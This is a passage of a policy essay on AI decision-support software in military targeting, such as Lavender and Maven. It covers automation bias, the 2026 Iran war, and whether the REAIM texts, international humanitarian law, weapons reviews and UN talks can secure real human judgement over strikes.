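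People may rely on advice most when they have little evidence of their own, which would explain these results. If so, an officer looking at a Lavender rating is closer to Holbrook's participants than to a cadet watching a video, because a phone record doesn't show whether someone belongs to an armed group.

Trained targeting staff differ from most of these samples. They work in teams, can consult lawyers and may be able to ask for more intelligence. They may also face pressures that the experiments did not reproduce, such as a commander who wants more targets, or months of working with software that has nearly always been right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate. They add that if an organisation's official procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than is warranted, the organisation is at fault,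 and a test of individual psychology would miss this. Training may help, but Horowitz cautioned in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### The case for using the software

People also make fatal mistakes by ignoring machines. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The opposite failure occurred in 2003, when, according to Horowitz and Kahn, faults in the Patriot system and a habit of defaulting to its automated settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

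Human advisers also sway decisions. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. After hearing their adviser's recommendation, 49 percent of those with a robot and 48 percent of those with a human changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again.

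The ICRC suggests protecting civilians with tools that track where civilians are, recognise protected emblems or help planners choose a less destructive weapon. Software can also free up staff. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had over 2,000 support staff. A commander could use the spare time and people to check targets more thoroughly or to attack more targets.

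Defenders of these systems are right that the fair comparison is with targeting without AI under the same pressure, not with an ideal officer who has unlimited time. But comparing individual strikes is not enough. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back, partly because they could not strike everything. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that producing targets faster erodes this restraint even if every strike is lawful. If software cut average civilian deaths per strike from two to one but raised the number of strikes from 100 to 500, total civilian deaths would rise from 200 to 500. As a remedy, they consider presuming that AI-assisted strikes are unlawful when civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky accepts that this could encourage forces under attack to place more of their troops among civilians,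 and that armies might cause as much destruction without the software.

To make the comparison, researchers would need records of every proposed target, including those officers rejected. They would have to show whether software or an analyst proposed each target, what evidence the officer looked at, how long the review took and how much civilian harm the officer expected. Researchers would also need an independent count of who died. They would have to compare similar targets under the same rules, because software would look better than analysts if it handled the easier cases. A rejection rate of 1 percent could mean either that the software is excellent or that officers aren't checking its recommendations. A military could find out which by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many its staff catch.

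### The 2026 war with Iran

During the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, decision support software that reportedly runs Anthropic's language model Claude. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that such software was key to how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, include Iran among the conflicts in which armed forces have built language models into their work. They argue that human oversight of these systems meets the requirement for a "human in the loop" in name only.

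The reported time saving does not show that commanders exercised less judgement. If software cuts the time needed to gather intelligence from five hours to five minutes, and the commander still spends an hour considering it, the commander's judgement has not been reduced. Judgement suffers if the commander also spends less time considering the intelligence, or if so many targets arrive that nobody has an hour for each.

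A deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab has become part of the debate over AI targeting. We cannot tell from the strike alone whether AI played any part, because outdated records or human error can also put a school on a target list. To establish that AI was involved, investigators would have to find out who or what proposed the target, what data the proposal was based on, and what the approving officer saw.

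At a hearing on military AI held by the US House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She questioned whether one person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time to stop it, and said that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that this speed makes it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

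A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The witnesses were concerned with software that influences the commander before any weapon is involved. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies the ethics of war, urged policymakers to consider more than a system's degree of autonomy. He said they should also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Chapa said statistical systems can fail in ways that traditional software does not, because a small change in the input may lead to a very different output. The more complex systems may also be hard to audit, because investigators can struggle to reconstruct how a system arrived at a recommendation.

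## Do voluntary REAIM norms constrain these systems?

None of the three REAIM texts is legally binding. A government that endorses one makes a political commitment, with no inspectors, complaints procedure or penalty to enforce it. Such a commitment could still change how armed forces use AI DSS if governments wrote it into training, contracts and orders. Any change would depend on what the clauses commit governments to do and which governments have endorsed them.

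### What the texts ask for

REAIM's *Call to Action*, from the 2023 summit in The Hague, does not mention decision support by name. In paragraph 6, endorsers note that AI can "shape and impact decision making" and say they will work to keep people responsible for decisions. In paragraph 12, they stress human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". That phrase could mean either that armed forces should give reviewers enough time, or that nobody should expect much from reviewers who lack it.

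The *Blueprint for Action* from the Seoul summit (REAIM, 2024) lists "decision-support systems for combat operations" among the high-impact uses that could deserve particular attention from policymakers. Endorsers also acknowledge that military staff should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" what AI produces. Including trust in that list is odd, given the concern about automation bias.

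*Pathways to Action*, from the 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña, contains the summit series' first clause on how people should use AI decision support systems. Under paragraph 12, they "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The appropriate level of human involvement depends on the operational context, the system's function, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue. Other paragraphs cover training before operational use, audit trails, and better user interfaces.

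The 2026 text uses weaker verbs than a summary suggests. Every recommendation follows the words "we invite all stakeholders, as applicable", and the verb in paragraph 12 is "emphasise". If that paragraph is read literally, endorsers invite one another to emphasise that software should not replace judgement, but do not promise to prevent it from doing so. The clause on audit trails is firmer, because in it endorsers invite states to "maintain" them.

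In 2023 the United States led work on a separate text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Its definition of AI includes "generating recommendations" and software that performs only digital tasks, so it covers systems like Lavender and Maven. Endorsers state that they "will" implement its measures and release appropriate information about how they do so. One measure is to train the people who use or approve the use of military AI to make informed judgements and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". None of the REAIM texts mentions automation bias by name.

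### Applying the clauses to a 20-second check

The 20-second check that Abraham's sources described for names from Lavender conflicts most clearly with "support, not replace", because the officer judges only the target's sex and relies on the software to determine whether he belongs to an armed group. The check also conflicts with the Blueprint's clause on tracing outputs, because an officer who never sees the underlying intelligence cannot explain why a name is on the list.

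An army could reply that paragraph 12 requires only "appropriate" involvement, that the weeks after 7 October were exceptional, and that staff estimated civilian harm separately. This defence is weak because estimating civilian harm does not show that the target is a fighter, but no REAIM text gives anyone the authority to reject it.

The training clauses are easier to satisfy. An army could teach every officer about Lavender's limits, including its reported 10 percent error rate, and then order them to spend 20 seconds on each name. This would meet the Political Declaration's training provision but leave the officers no time to use their training.

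A log of what the officer viewed, and for how long, could establish what happened. The 2026 text calls for audit trails but does not specify what they should record or who may read them. The Political Declaration says a state's own "relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit the methods, data sources and documentation behind its military AI. Under either text, the armed forces could be left investigating themselves, and the public would still depend on unnamed officers for information.

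Even a proven breach would have no consequences under the REAIM texts. Other governments could criticise the army or stop sharing technology with it, but a prosecutor would have to rely on international humanitarian law. In October 2023, the only REAIM text was the Call to Action, which Israel had not endorsed. Ynetnews reported that Israel attended the summit but feared that such a commitment would put it at a disadvantage against its enemies.

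### Which governments accepted them

Support for the texts has fallen, especially among the strongest military powers. The table combines counts from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) with the later list of 45 endorsers in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

| Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (2023) | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
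| Blueprint for Action (2024) | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action (2026) | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

(Ynetnews put the 2023 figure at over 60.) Israel is not among the 45 either. Ukraine, which uses AI heavily in a current war, does support the 2026 text, as do Britain, France and Germany.

Eighty-five states attended the A Coruña summit, but most did not endorse its joint declaration. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, gives several reasons. Delegates blamed tension between the United States and its European allies. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do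 not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

The United States' decision not to endorse the 2026 text is better explained by a general change of policy than by the text becoming specific enough to matter. The country voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, before the A Coruña summit. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), it has also suspended its work on the Political Declaration, which it had led. It declined to endorse the 2026 text in the same month that it and Israel began air strikes on Iran, in which American forces used Maven to help identify targets.

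### Can non-binding texts still make a difference?

Critics have good grounds for calling the texts vague. "Appropriate" human involvement could mean anything from a glance to an hour's study, and no clause sets a minimum standard of evidence for approving a recommendation. The Blueprint's endorsers also stress that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and development.

The national-security exceptions in the 2026 text are narrower than critics sometimes suggest. They cover information sharing and visits, but not the clause on human judgement. They may still make that clause ineffective in practice, because outsiders need information about how an army approves targets to tell whether it complies.

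A further objection is that voluntary language can make existing duties look optional. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, warn that discussion of "responsible" and "ethical" use may overlook binding human rights law. The 2026 REAIM text gives this warning some support, because its list of invitations includes both appointing a chief responsible AI officer and complying with international law, which states must do anyway.

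The best argument for the summits is that they gave governments a shared vocabulary and then brought the subject to a wider audience. The summit documents at first referred to AI's influence on decisions without naming decision support, but within three years they gave it its own clause. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits, also sponsored two UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI. Resolution 79/239 (2024) asked the UN secretary-general to collect views and write a report, and resolution 80/58 (2025) arranged three days of talks in Geneva.

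The second resolution had far more support than any REAIM text. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 166 states voted for it and five abstained. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The American delegation objected that it could lead towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. China voted in favour, although it had endorsed neither of the last two REAIM texts.

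This shows that REAIM has influenced diplomacy, but not that it has influenced targeting. A government can vote to hold talks much more easily than it can accept a rule about how its officers approve strikes. A willing defence ministry could still use the texts, for instance by refusing to buy targeting software that does not log how long each review takes. RSIS argues that future summits should focus on putting safeguards into practice instead of producing more documents. The 2026 text left out three of the five core recommendations of REAIM's own expert commission, including one for a permanent forum where states could have followed up on their commitments.

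### Existing law and weapons reviews

International humanitarian law has an advantage over the REAIM texts because it binds every party to a conflict, whatever its government has endorsed. But it is hard to prove that an officer could feasibly have checked more, since this usually has to be done after the strike and often without access to the army's records.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a weapons review, in which a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" determines whether international law would prohibit its use. Neither Israel nor the United States is a party to the Protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty binds states that aren't.

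It is also uncertain whether the duty of review covers advisory software. On a narrow reading, Lavender needs no review because it is a database that injures nobody, and the bombs used in the strikes have already been reviewed. On a broader reading, an army that takes people's names from a model, checks them briefly and bombs those people's homes has adopted a method of warfare that includes the model. The broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since the software affects who dies. However, it needs a limit because maps and radios also help armies choose targets. One workable limit would be to review only software that nominates targets or estimates civilian harm.

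The summit texts do not settle whether AI decision support systems need legal review. The 2024 text only encourages effective review procedures. The 2026 text calls for reviews of AI-enabled "weapons, means, and methods of warfare", which repeats the disputed wording. The *Political Declaration* goes further by calling for "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" for all military AI capabilities, though a state could choose a step other than legal review.

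A single review before deployment would not be enough for a system like Lavender. If lawyers approved it at one threshold and commanders later lowered the threshold, the army would be using a list with an error rate that the lawyers had never examined. The same would apply if the army dropped a requirement for a second source without changing the software. Reviewers would need to approve the whole procedure and review it again whenever the threshold or the required checks changed.

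### Could the autonomous weapons talks cover decision support?

Governments could borrow from the rules they have discussed for autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support in the GGE on LAWS for a two-tier scheme, which would ban autonomous weapons that armed forces cannot use in compliance with IHL and put limits and requirements on the rest. For decision support, the first tier might ban software that nominates people without showing the evidence against them, and the second might require logs and repeated testing.

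The group is unlikely to write such rules. India, Japan and Singapore want to define an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, Britain and most others argue that selecting a target includes identifying it. Lavender falls outside both definitions because it does not engage targets. China, Israel, Russia and the United States have also insisted on keeping "lethal" in the definition. Governments that want to keep the mandate this narrow have little reason to extend it to software that doesn't fire weapons.

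Even so, the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most states in the group endorsed during the 2025 talks, could prove useful. It separates control from judgement, so it fits decision support better than "meaningful human control" does.

Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC consider human control and judgement an implicit requirement of international humanitarian law, while the United States regards them as useful guidance on how to comply with it. If the first view prevailed, it would be hard to argue that the law requires human judgement for autonomous weapons but not for decision support systems that list people to bomb.

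In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to set a mandate for further talks on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which favours a treaty, reports that a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The convention works by consensus, and Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By the last morning, "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not be binding. The talks will continue for two more years (AP, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

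### A separate process at the UN

The Geneva exchanges of 15–17 June 2026, held under resolution 80/58, were the first UN gathering on military AI as a whole. Unlike in the GGE, participants could discuss decision support without arguing over whether it was a weapon. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that they considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions about killing people. They agreed on none of these options. Russia opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend.

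Joris and colleagues add that Israel and most of the big technology companies in the field did not take an active part. The exchanges included thirteen sessions, but only one hour was given to existing and emerging proposals on norms. Joris and colleagues also criticise participants for treating data as a neutral input. In Lavender's case, that would mean overlooking whether the army had a lawful basis for collecting surveillance records on most of Gaza's residents. Under human rights law, that question arises when the data is collected, long before an officer checks a name.

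Companies may get guidelines of their own. In October 2026, UNIDIR announced a framework for responsible industry behaviour, which ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) describes as practical and voluntary. It could influence how developers design logs and interfaces, but would have the same enforcement problem as the REAIM texts. The United States has kept some connection to this work. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers had funded the institute's new centre on AI, peace and security.

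Most states at the June exchanges wanted a new UN process, and many favoured a working group open to every member state. Just Security pointed out that the group's sponsors had a timing problem, because the Assembly's disarmament committee would meet in October, before the decision on the GGE's future. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on 29 October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. That vote does not settle whether the UN will create a working group on military AI more broadly.

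Such a group would also have to choose a decision rule. Just Security suggests that requiring consensus might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, since each could block whatever it disliked. The November talks showed the drawback of that rule. Majority voting would make stronger texts possible, but the countries that use these systems most could reject them. States could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the conventions on landmines and cluster munitions, but the main users could stay out of those agreements too.

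Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. Endorsers could use the summit to agree on what an audit trail for a targeting recommendation must record and who may inspect it. They could apply that standard to their own forces without American or Russian consent.
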